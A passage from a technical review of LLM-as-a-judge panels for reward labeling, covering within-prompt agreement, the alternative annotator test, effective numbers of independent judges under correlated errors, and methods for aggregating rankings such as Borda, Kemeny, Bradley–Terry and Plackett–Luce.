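The overall correlation was higher for all five judges but still ranked them correctly by usefulness, so it is more reliable for comparing judges than for deciding whether one is good enough. Landesberg estimates that a judge needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42 to achieve half of the possible gain on this data, and 0.76 to achieve three quarters. The exact figures may not carry over to other data, because the reference labels came from an earlier data release and are only a proxy for quality.

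The size of the gap depends on the data. On a set of mathematics problems with 32 attempted solutions each, most of the variation in correctness was within problems, and the correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems. The most worrying result is from a pilot closer to training conditions, in which one model wrote all four answers to each prompt. GPT-4.1-mini's scores correlated with GPT-5.2's at 0.70 overall but at 0.29 within prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini achieved only 2.2% of the possible gain. The 2.2% figure is very uncertain because the pilot had just 24 prompts.

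Including obviously bad answers also inflates agreement. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, with no change in how well it separated the other four answers. The same can happen with rankings. If J1 to J4 also ranked a sixth, broken answer and all put it last, W would rise from 0.81 to 0.89 and the mean tau from 0.60 to 0.73, although the judges would agree no better about A to E.

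For training, what matters is how far the judges agree within each prompt, because both best-of-K selection and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt. Landesberg tested only selection, but the same reasoning should apply to GRPO. A developer with scores can calculate tau for each prompt and average the results, using tau-b if there are ties. Separate ranked lists for each prompt can only show agreement within prompts, because they contain no information about which prompts are easy. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole prompts, as in Landesberg's audit, because answers to the same prompt are not independent. Agreement over all prompts is still appropriate for comparing whole models, since that comparison uses the average across prompts.

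### Levels found in practice

Acharya and colleagues found a mean pairwise correlation among 13 judges of 0.49 on both HelpSteer 2 and HelpSteer 3, which have human labels, and 0.71 on UltraFeedback, which was labeled by GPT-4. They attribute the higher figure to judges having learned from similar grading criteria. That may be right, but the correlation between judges is calculated without the dataset's labels, and a wider spread of quality among the answers would also raise it.

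*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that reliability statistics depend partly on the samples scored, not only on the judge. A panel's alpha on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its alpha on another. A developer still needs trusted labels to measure a judge's accuracy, and has to vary the wording of the judge's instructions to measure how much the judge depends on it.

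Prabhakar, Pan and Ankisettipalli (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO*, measured how far LLM judges agreed with each other and with human labels before using one to train a search reranker. Five judges (Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, a Mistral model and OSS-20B) ranked passages by relevance in similar orders and mostly agreed on whether a passage contained the answer. The judge that would supply the training rewards matched 174 of 188 human relevance labels (92.6%), with a kappa of 0.84. Most of its errors were relevant passages that it marked as irrelevant.

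These two figures imply chance agreement of a little over half, so the labels were close to balanced and prevalence didn't distort the kappa much. But the sample was small, and a 95% interval for the match rate runs from about 88% to 96%. The check also differed from the judge's job in training, which was to reward whole rankings of passages. A judge that separates relevant passages from irrelevant ones well may still order the relevant ones poorly.

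LLM judges' agreement with experts varies widely between tasks. In the 13 medical studies that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* compared, the correlation between judge and expert scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69.

Judges that agree closely can also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item in the whole dataset. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a unanimous verdict from ten judges provides about as much evidence as one from 3.5 independent judges.

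### Whether a judge can replace a person

People disagree with one another, so even a good human annotator would not always match the majority. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that there is no accepted threshold for kappa, correlation or similar measures to show that a judge agrees with people closely enough. Their alt-test instead compares the judge with individual people.

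At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one person and, for each item, measures how well that person's label matches those of the remaining people, and how well the judge's label does. For categories, the measure is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label. Let ρ_judge be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and ρ_person the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that person if a statistical test supports

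ρ_judge > ρ_person − ε.

The allowance ε reflects the judge's lower cost. The researcher repeats the test for each person, corrects for running several tests, and passes the judge if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose that on 100 items the judge matches the other people better on 20, the left-out person matches them better on 25, and the two tie on 55. Then ρ_judge is 0.75 and ρ_person is 0.80. If all three people give the same results, the judge passes with ε at 0.2 and fails with ε at 0.1. So a judge can pass while doing slightly worse than the people it would replace.

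Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more and are more reliable. Across their ten datasets, nearly every model failed when ε was below 0.05 and nearly every model passed when it was above 0.3. A reported pass therefore means little unless the report also gives ε and the level of agreement among the human annotators.

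None of the six models tested passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of graded summaries, when prompted without examples. These are the two datasets closest to judging model outputs. With four examples in the prompt, two models passed on SummEval. A small Mistral model came closest to the people on SummEval by the test's own measure, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with theirs. Prevalence was also a problem here, because people had given 89% of summaries the top mark for consistency and Mistral gave mostly top marks too.

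The alt-test needs enough labels from each person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated ten pairs each, which left too few ratings per person for the pass mark to be informative. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. Their procedure repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the judge's label. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples,

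α with the judge > α of the people − 0.1 × (1 − α of the people).

To pass, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. Omar and colleagues could check the result against known answers on one set of images. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

On 20 datasets, with step-by-step prompting, judges passed the alt-test in 71 of 201 cases, or 35%. The results depended heavily on the task, with every judge passing on the sentiment of restaurant reviews and none on persuasiveness. Choosing the best prompt for each judge afterwards raised the total to 95. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of grading students' answers, shows how much such a choice can inflate the results. At least one combination of model and prompt passed the alt-test on 90 of 103 grading criteria,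 but only 42% of all combinations tested passed. A developer who picks the winning combination should test it again on new items.

A pass also means little if the people barely agree with each other. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge giving random labels never passed when the people's alpha was above 0.1, but sometimes passed when it was lower. They recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their preference datasets were below that threshold, with values from 0.01 to 0.12 for images, video and speech. MultiPref, which contains preferences between text answers, had an alpha of 0.28, which rose to 0.33 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one person.

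Human labels are expensive, so developers need to estimate a judge's agreement with people from a small set of labeled items. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) chooses that set by drawing 20 random subsets and keeping the one on which the judge's agreement with other LLM judges is closest to its agreement with them on the full dataset. People then label only that subset. This reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with using a single random subset. A developer with a panel of judges already has the LLM verdicts that the method needs.

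Passing either test justifies using the judge in place of one more annotator from the same pool on the same task. The judge's labels may still be wrong, because neither test can detect a bias that the judge shares with the annotators. If the judge will be used for training, the test items should be pairs or rankings of responses to the same prompt, since a judge could match people's scores well just by recognizing easy prompts.

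The tests also don't justify replacing all the people with a panel. They replace only one person at a time with a judge, and four judges that each pass may still make the same mistakes. However, a developer can test the panel's consensus label as if it came from a single annotator. Calderon and colleagues did something similar by taking a majority vote across all their models and several prompting methods. On samples of 100 items and three people from five datasets, the vote on average beat fewer than half of the people on every dataset, and only 1% of them on MT-Bench.

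## Estimating how many independent opinions a panel holds

A vote among judges can correct mistakes only if the judges make different ones. Adding more judges that make the same mistakes only makes a wrong verdict look better supported. With a few hundred trusted labels, a developer can estimate how much the mistakes of a panel's judges overlap.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the number of voters grows, and approaches certainty. For example, if each judge picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, a majority vote of three independent judges is right 78.4% of the time, and a vote of nine is right 90.1% of the time. If each judge is right less than half the time, larger panels are less accurate.

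Judges are independent if, for a given correct verdict, one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Their verdicts can still be related, since accurate judges often agree because they are right. If instead every judge errs on the same 30% of pairs, each judge is right 70% of the time, and so is the majority, whether the panel has three members or ninety-nine.

### The Kish formula

The statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for this kind of redundancy in survey samples. To apply it to judges, a developer gives each judge a 1 on every item it gets wrong and a 0 on every item it gets right, calculates the correlation between each two judges' lists, and averages these correlations. For k judges with a mean error correlation of φ, the effective number of judges is

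n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent lists of errors divides the variance by k, but averaging correlated lists divides it only by n_eff. The panel counts as k judges when φ is 0 and as one judge when φ is 1.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple measured a mean error correlation of 0.391 among nine judges. The nine judges therefore count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18 independent judges. Four judges with the same mean correlation would count as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.391) = 4/2.173 = 1.84.

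| Judges | Effective number at a correlation of 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 1.84 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

The number of effective independent judges cannot exceed 1/φ, so adding more judges with this correlation would never give the equivalent of three independent ones. The formula uses the same correlation for every pair of judges. A check without this assumption gave 2.16 for the same panel.

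The effective number depends on the judges' errors, so a developer can't calculate it from agreement alone. For example, J1 to J4 have the same mean tau whether J3 was wrong to rank B above A or the other three were all wrong. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 to 300 labeled items.

A high effective number isn't a sign of quality either. Nine judges that guess at random have uncorrelated errors, so their effective number is nine. Kohli recommends caution when the effective number is below half the actual number, but the correlation needed to cross this threshold depends heavily on panel size. Nine judges fall below it once the correlation passes 0.125, four judges once it passes 0.33, and two judges never do. It makes more sense to report the effective number beside the accuracy of the panel and of its members.

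### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli's judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labeled every item. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations. The label that most people chose counted as correct. A fourth test used RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

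| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

For the last row, Kohli estimated how often each judge gave each verdict, then simulated judges that voted independently at those rates. On the three inference datasets, the rates varied with how much people disagreed about the item, so the prediction already allows for some items being harder than others. The real panel still fell 8 to 22 points short of the prediction there.

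The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it everywhere else. But the best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, and a developer needs labels to identify it. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so a developer without labels would still expect better results from the panel than from a judge picked at random.

On MNLI, the judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Unanimity is therefore useful evidence, but a developer who trained only on the unanimous labels would still have one wrong label in eleven. If judges of this accuracy were independent, about one unanimous label in 5,000 would be wrong.

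Mixing families helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different ones, and the three most similar pairs were all from different families, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. Choosing judges by measured correlation worked better. The least similar pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, counted as 1.72 independent judges, and the best four counted as 2.09, nearly as many as all nine. These panels were selected and evaluated on the same items, so they would probably do a little worse on new data.

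Changing the prompt's wording or the sampling temperature made almost no difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%, which is a reason to retest the whole panel after adopting a prompt that improves one judge.

Changing the voting rule helped little. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and using the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's actual performance and the performance predicted for independent judges on any dataset. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

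The inference datasets are unusually contentious, which makes some of these figures look worse than they would on ordinary items. The sample has equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement, and at least 80% of people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, no label got even half of the human votes, so a "wrong" judge sometimes agreed with a large minority of people. But even on the 179 clearer items, the effective number was only 2.67. RewardBench, which has definite answers, had the lowest effective number of the four datasets, at 1.99.

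The inference items are also one or two sentences long, with two or three possible verdicts. Ranking long answers gives judges more chances to make separate careless mistakes, which would raise the effective number, and more chances to share a preference for length or formatting, which would lower it. The figure of 2.2 may therefore not carry over to such a task.

### Errors shared across developers

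*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found similar results in much larger sets of models. Across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Even unrelated models would probably agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But models that choose the same wrong option because it is plausible will still vote for it together.

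Pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in 130 models, comparing each only with models from other developers. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. They warned that the trend could undermine panels of judges.

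So replacing weak judges with strong ones may raise accuracy while lowering the effective number of independent opinions. This can be worthwhile, since a panel with fewer errors is useful even if its members share most of them. But the remaining errors are harder to notice because fewer judges dissent.

The results in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) fit this pattern. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

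Errors that a judge shares with the model it grades can also inflate that model's score. Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the key for grading other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers without a key, and the judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A policy trained on such verdicts could be rewarded for mistakes it already shares with the judge.

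Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on weaker models' labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model gained more when the two made different mistakes. This link was much weaker, but still present, after controlling for the difference in their accuracy. A developer choosing judges for training therefore has reason to compare the judges' errors with the policy's errors as well as with each other's.

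### Why consensus does better on mathematics

Liu, whose four models solved the problems themselves, got much better results from consensus. On 500 competition mathematics problems, consensus picked a correct solution 96.6% of the time, against 94.6% for the better of two process reward models, which score each step of a solution. On 198 graduate science questions, it scored 35.9% against 32.3%, a difference within noise. The strongest learned scorer on the mathematics problems was a reward model that grades whole solutions. It scored 95.6%, which was not significantly below consensus.

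Liu's four models had a mean error correlation of 0.47, so by the Kish formula they count as 1.66 independent models. That is somewhat better than the 1.32 from sampling one model four times, where the correlation was 0.68, but no better than Kohli's panel.

The important difference is in the wrong answers. The Kish formula measures whether models fail on the same items, but not whether they give the same wrong answer. Two judges that both err on a choice between A and B must agree, whereas two models that both fail a mathematics problem may give different numbers. Liu expresses this as

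P(all M models give the same wrong answer) = s^M × P(all M models are wrong),

where s is the chance that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer, with other wrong answers all different.

If four models are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.47, Liu's assumptions about how difficulty varies imply that all four are right on 48.2% of items and all four are wrong on 11.4%. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on only 0.8%.

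| Kind of answer | s | Unanimous and wrong | Accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | 1 | 11.4% | 80.9% |
| Open answer | 0.5 | 0.7% | 98.5% |

Measured accuracy shows a similar contrast. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on the competition mathematics problems, but 76.9% on the graduate science questions and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. Liu examined the six science questions where the models' unanimous answer was marked wrong. Two were grading errors. In the other four, the models shared an assumption or an omission, such as giving an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram.

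Judging the quality of answers is closer to the two-way choice. Judges that all prefer longer answers will tend toward the same wrong order, even though five answers can be ranked in 120 ways. Liu's models also worked without seeing the candidates, so they couldn't be swayed by a fluent but mistaken solution, as a judge can.

The two studies agree on one point. Liu reports that voting doesn't beat the strongest model when the models differ greatly in strength. On a programming test, the consensus passed 90.9% of problems and the best model passed 93.3%.

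Liu also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the consensus of three models from other families. The Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 school mathematics problems, and Liu trained it on the solutions whose answers matched the consensus. Its score on the competition problems rose by 4.5 points, compared with 5.5 when Liu selected solutions using the true answers and 1.5 when Liu used the model's own majority answer. With a larger Qwen model, the gains were 8.5, 10.5 and 9.0 points respectively, so the outside consensus no longer had an advantage over the model's own majority. Each figure comes from a single training run.

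### Discounting correlated judges

If judges repeat one another, a voting rule can give their agreement less weight. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of true quality, shared influences such as length or style, and direct links between particular judges. It uses the correlations between judges' scores to separate links that involve only a few judges from hidden factors that affect many. It then takes the strongest hidden factor to be quality and weights the judges by how closely their scores follow it.

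On UltraFeedback, CARE's average error was 0.623, compared with 0.851 for majority vote and 0.686 for simple averaging. The headline reduction of 26.8% is relative to majority vote, and the reduction relative to averaging is about 9%. Averaging is the fairer comparison for scores because majority vote ignores how far apart they are. For preferences between two answers, the results depended on the version of CARE. On one dataset, one version scored 69.5% and the other 54.3%, while majority vote scored 62.6%.

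The method's weak point is its assumption that the strongest shared factor is quality. If every judge responds more to markdown than to correctness, the method could mistake formatting for quality and favor the judges most susceptible to it. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor when this is a risk. Most of Soumik's judges had a strong style bias, so the human ratings seem worth collecting.

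Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model from physics to describe how pairs of judges vote together. Let v_j be 1 if judge j approves an answer and 0 if it doesn't. The log-odds that the answer is good are

b + Σ c_j v_j + Σ d_jk v_j v_k,

where the last sum runs over pairs of judges. If two judges are linked in the same way on good and bad answers, their d is 0. If this holds for every pair, the rule reduces to a weighted vote with weights that allow for the links. The method needs no labels. It alternates between estimating which answers are good and re-estimating how the judges behave.

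The pair terms can matter a great deal. The paper describes a case in which judges vote almost independently on bad answers but as a bloc on good ones, usually to approve them but sometimes to reject them. Each judge is right more than half the time. A rule that assumes independence treats every rejecting bloc as overwhelming evidence against the answer, and adding judges does not fix this. A rule that treats a strong bloc in either direction as a sign of a good answer makes almost no errors. The example is artificial, but it shows that patterns of agreement can hold information that counting votes discards.

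Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the method with six judges on three yes-or-no tasks. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* gives results for a panel of ten.

| Task | Weighted vote, six judges | Ising model, six judges | Weighted vote, ten judges | Ising model, ten judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 82% | 90% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 72% | 79% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
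| Accuracy of a summary | 61% | 68% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

These gains are much larger than any Kohli found from reweighting. Kohli expects methods such as CARE to have the same limit, but did not test CARE or an Ising model. The tasks also differ, and the gains here are over other voting rules, not over the best single judge, which was the stronger baseline in Kohli's tests.

The Ising method needs plenty of data and a fairly large panel. The six-judge results used 1,000 to 3,000 unlabeled items per task. Four judges voting yes or no can produce only 16 patterns of votes, which give 15 independent frequencies, but the full model has 21 unknowns. No amount of unlabeled data can determine them all. For a panel the size of J1 to J4, a developer would have to use the simpler version of the model or measure the judges' shared errors on labeled items.

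## Combining several rankings into one label

Nearly every rule for merging the rankings of J1 to J4 gives the order A, B, C, D, E. The rules give different results when judges disagree more or one of them fails, and they differ in how much of the disagreement they record. None can remove an error that most judges share, so changing the voting rule helped Kohli's nine judges very little.

### Borda counts and majority votes

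In a Borda count, each judge gives an answer one point for every answer the judge ranks below it. With five answers, first place is worth 4 points and last place 0.

| Judge | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| J2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| J3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| J4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

Majority voting decides each pair of answers separately. The judges split 3–1 on four pairs and agree on the other six, and all ten majorities fit the order A, B, C, D, E. A related rule, Copeland voting, ranks answers by how many of these pairwise comparisons they win, here 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Four judges can tie 2–2 on a pair, which is a small reason to use an odd number of judges.

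Borda and majority voting can pick different winners. Suppose two judges rank four answers A, B, C, D and a third ranks them B, C, D, A. Two of the three judges rank A first, so A wins by majority. But B wins under Borda, with 7 points to A's 6.

The Borda result isn't necessarily worse, because Borda counts how far apart each judge placed A and B, which a majority vote ignores. The third judge put A last, perhaps because it found a serious error. But the distance between A and B depends on which other answers are in the list. Without C and D, A would have beaten B under either rule. A few extra weak answers can therefore change which good answer wins when a policy generates the candidates.

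### Cycles and the Kemeny ranking

Majority voting has a different problem, which Condorcet also described. Suppose three judges rank three answers as follows:

| Judge | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

Majority voting can produce a cycle even when each judge's ranking is consistent, whereas a single judge's pairwise verdicts form a cycle only when the judge contradicts itself. Among three judges, for example, two may prefer A to B, two B to C, and two C to A. A Borda count then ties the three answers at 3 points each. If three judges ranked three answers at random, a cycle would occur about 1 in 18 times.

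Arrow's impossibility theorem, which *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs* restates, shows that with three or more answers, no rule can do all of the following: accept every possible set of rankings, always return a complete ranking, respect unanimous preferences, order each pair only by how the judges ordered that pair, and avoid simply copying one judge. Borda fails the condition on pairs, since C and D affected the order of A and B. Majority voting does not always return a ranking.

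The Kemeny ranking, which resolves cycles, is the order with the fewest disagreements, summed over all judges and pairs. For J1 to J4, the order A, B, C, D, E has 0 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 disagreements. No order can have fewer, because the judges disagree on four pairs and any order must contradict at least one judge on each.

In the three-judge cycle, each judge's ranking has four pairwise disagreements with the judges' rankings, and every other order has five, so the Kemeny method produces a three-way tie. It can produce a single ranking when the majorities differ in size. If four judges give the first ranking, three give the second and two give the third, A beats B by 6–3, B beats C by 7–2, and C beats A by 5–4. The Kemeny ranking is then A, B, C, which contradicts only the narrowest majority.

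*LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) compared Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and other rules for combining the rankings that language models gave one another's answers. Kemeny's results agreed most closely and most consistently with human rankings. Finding the best Kemeny order becomes impractical for long lists, but this hardly matters for a panel ranking five answers, which have only 120 possible orders. A computer can still search the roughly 3.6 million orders of ten answers.

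Hu and colleagues use a faster approximation. They add up all the judges' pairwise verdicts, then order the answers from both ends. Answers that no remaining answer beats go to the front, and answers that beat no remaining answer go to the back. If no answer of either kind remains, the answer with the most wins minus losses goes next at the front. They then delete the verdicts that contradict this order and rank each answer by how many others it still beats, directly or through a chain of verdicts.

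With three small judges choosing among ten answers, this method averaged 57.0 across five benchmarks, compared with 54.9 for adding up the verdicts without removing cycles and 53.7 for majority voting. Qwen2-72B judging alone, with its own cycles removed, scored 55.0. Hu and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true preferences with a probability that approaches 1 as judges are added. The proof assumes that each judge errs less than half the time and that judges err independently, which is not true of real panels.

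### Bradley–Terry, Thurstone and Plackett–Luce

A statistical model can estimate the size of the gaps between answers from how often the judges disagree. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score s and assumes that

P(a judge prefers i to j) = σ(s_i − s_j),

where σ is the same squeezing function as in the reward model's loss. That loss is the Bradley–Terry model with a neural network supplying the scores. The best-fitting scores are those that make the observed verdicts most probable. For J1 to J4, they are about 3.1 for A, 1.7 for B, 0 for C, −1.7 for D and −3.1 for E. Only the differences matter. The model gives A an 80% chance of beating B, a little above the judges' 75%, because A's perfect record against the other three answers also counts.

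When every judge compares every pair of answers, Bradley–Terry scores rank the answers in the same order as a Borda count. This is because the best fit makes each answer's expected number of wins equal its actual number, which is its Borda total. The Bradley–Terry model is therefore also sensitive to weak answers. Its advantage over a Borda count is greatest when some comparisons are missing, because it accounts for the strength of each answer's opponents.

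Thurstone's model, which is older, assumes that a judge perceives each answer's quality with some normally distributed noise and prefers whichever seems better. If the noise has a variance of 1 for each answer, then

P(a judge prefers i to j) = Φ((s_i − s_j)/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two curves have nearly the same shape, and on most panels the choice between them makes little difference.

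The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking answer i is

exp(s_i) / (sum of exp(s) over the answers still left).

Suppose exp(s) is 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The chance of the ranking A, B, C is 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%, and the chance of the reverse is 1/7 × 1/3, or 5%. With only two answers, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry.

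Plackett–Luce suits listwise verdicts better than Bradley–Terry. Fitting Bradley–Terry means splitting a ranking of five answers into ten pairs, which treats one verdict as ten independent ones and makes the fit seem too certain. Plackett–Luce treats the same ranking as four successive choices of the best remaining answer. A developer can also fit it to only the first one or two choices from each list, which is useful when judges choose winners reliably but order the middle answers almost at random, as in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues.

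Bradley–Terry can also use degrees of preference. The "hard" version counts each comparison as a win or a loss, while the "soft" version uses the judge's probabilities, such as 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, tried both with eight small open-weight judges comparing 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. They first averaged each judge's probabilities over the two orders in which each pair was shown, to remove position bias.

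For several individual judges, the hard version matched human rankings better than the soft version. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.42. Qian and colleagues attribute this to contradictory probabilities, which distort the result less when only their direction is used. With all eight judges combined, the contradictions partly cancelled out and the soft version did better, at 0.49 against 0.47. These probabilities came from inside the models, and many commercial developers don't expose them. A rough substitute is the share of shuffled lists in which a judge puts A above B.

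### Giving each judge a reliability

The models so far assume that all judges are equally good at telling answers apart. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge k a sensitivity γ_k:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = σ(γ_k(s_i − s_j)).

If two answers differ by one point, a judge with a sensitivity (γ) of 2 prefers the better one 88% of the time, and a judge with a γ of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. The fitting procedure estimates the scores and each judge's γ together, without labels. Verdicts from a judge with a low γ have little effect on the scores. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) makes a similar change to Thurstone's model.

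In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the ordinary model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less often as comparisons accumulated. Ignoring the differences between judges biased the scores, and more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong values. Intervals from the model with judge sensitivities continued to contain the true scores close to 95% of the time. But the simulated data came from that same model, in which judges differ only in sensitivity and err independently.

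One set of rankings is not enough to estimate the sensitivities. J1 agrees with the consensus on all ten pairs, so increasing γ for J1 always improves the model's fit, and its estimate grows without limit. A developer has to fit one sensitivity per judge across many prompts, with separate answer scores for each prompt.

Qian and colleagues tested an equivalent model with soft labels. It raised the eight-judge panel's correlation with human rankings from 0.494 to 0.505. This was a negligible gain over the best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, which reached 0.504, but picking Gemma in advance would have required human labels.

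The estimated reliabilities correlated more strongly with how rarely the judges' preferences formed cycles (0.90) than with the judges' accuracy (0.72), so they measure consistency more than accuracy. A judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent, and Qian and colleagues warn that such a bias may remain in the consensus if most of the panel shares it.

A single reliability also can't represent a judge that is expert on some answers and ordinary on others. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, add a term for this. The log-odds that judge k prefers i to j become

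γ_k(μ_i − μ_j) + u_k · (v_i − v_j),

where μ contains the consensus scores, v describes other features of the answers, and u_k describes how judge k responds to those features. A constraint keeps v unrelated to μ, so that the second term captures only disagreement that the consensus can't explain.

One example uses three answers to a coding question. A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A coding expert prefers A to B, while two general-purpose judges prefer B. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first, and the uncertainty in that ranking shrinks as data accumulate. Varying the judges' sensitivities (γ) doesn't help, because no positive γ can reverse a judge's preference.

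The new model's consensus is still B, A, C, because two of the three judges prefer B. It also shows that the expert disagrees systematically, and it gives the expert's ranking separately. Someone still has to decide whether to believe the expert over the other two judges, because that can't be determined from the votes alone.

On three public datasets, the model predicted held-out verdicts better than a model with only sensitivities (65% against 58% on Chatbot Arena, 76% against 70% on MT-Bench, and 70% against 62% on UltraFeedback). This shows that judges have stable individual preferences, but it doesn't show that the consensus is closer to true quality.

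Yu, Wang and colleagues also added a biased source that favored a fixed group of models and cast about as many votes as the original panel. The table shows the correlation between the rankings before and after they added this source.

| Dataset | Model with disagreement term | Sensitivities only | Ordinary Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| MT-Bench | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
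| UltraFeedback | 0.62 | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| In-house data | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The extra term helped on all three public datasets, but UltraFeedback was the only one where much of the original ranking remained. The model seems more useful for finding an unusual judge than for making it safe to keep that judge.

### The longest ranking that enough judges support

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, use a simpler method that leaves out disputed answers. They needed labels for a learned scorer that grades answers by a written principle, such as a preference for clear language without jargon. They start from one judge's ranking and find the longest subsequence in which at least K judges support every pairwise preference. They repeat this for each judge and keep the longest result.

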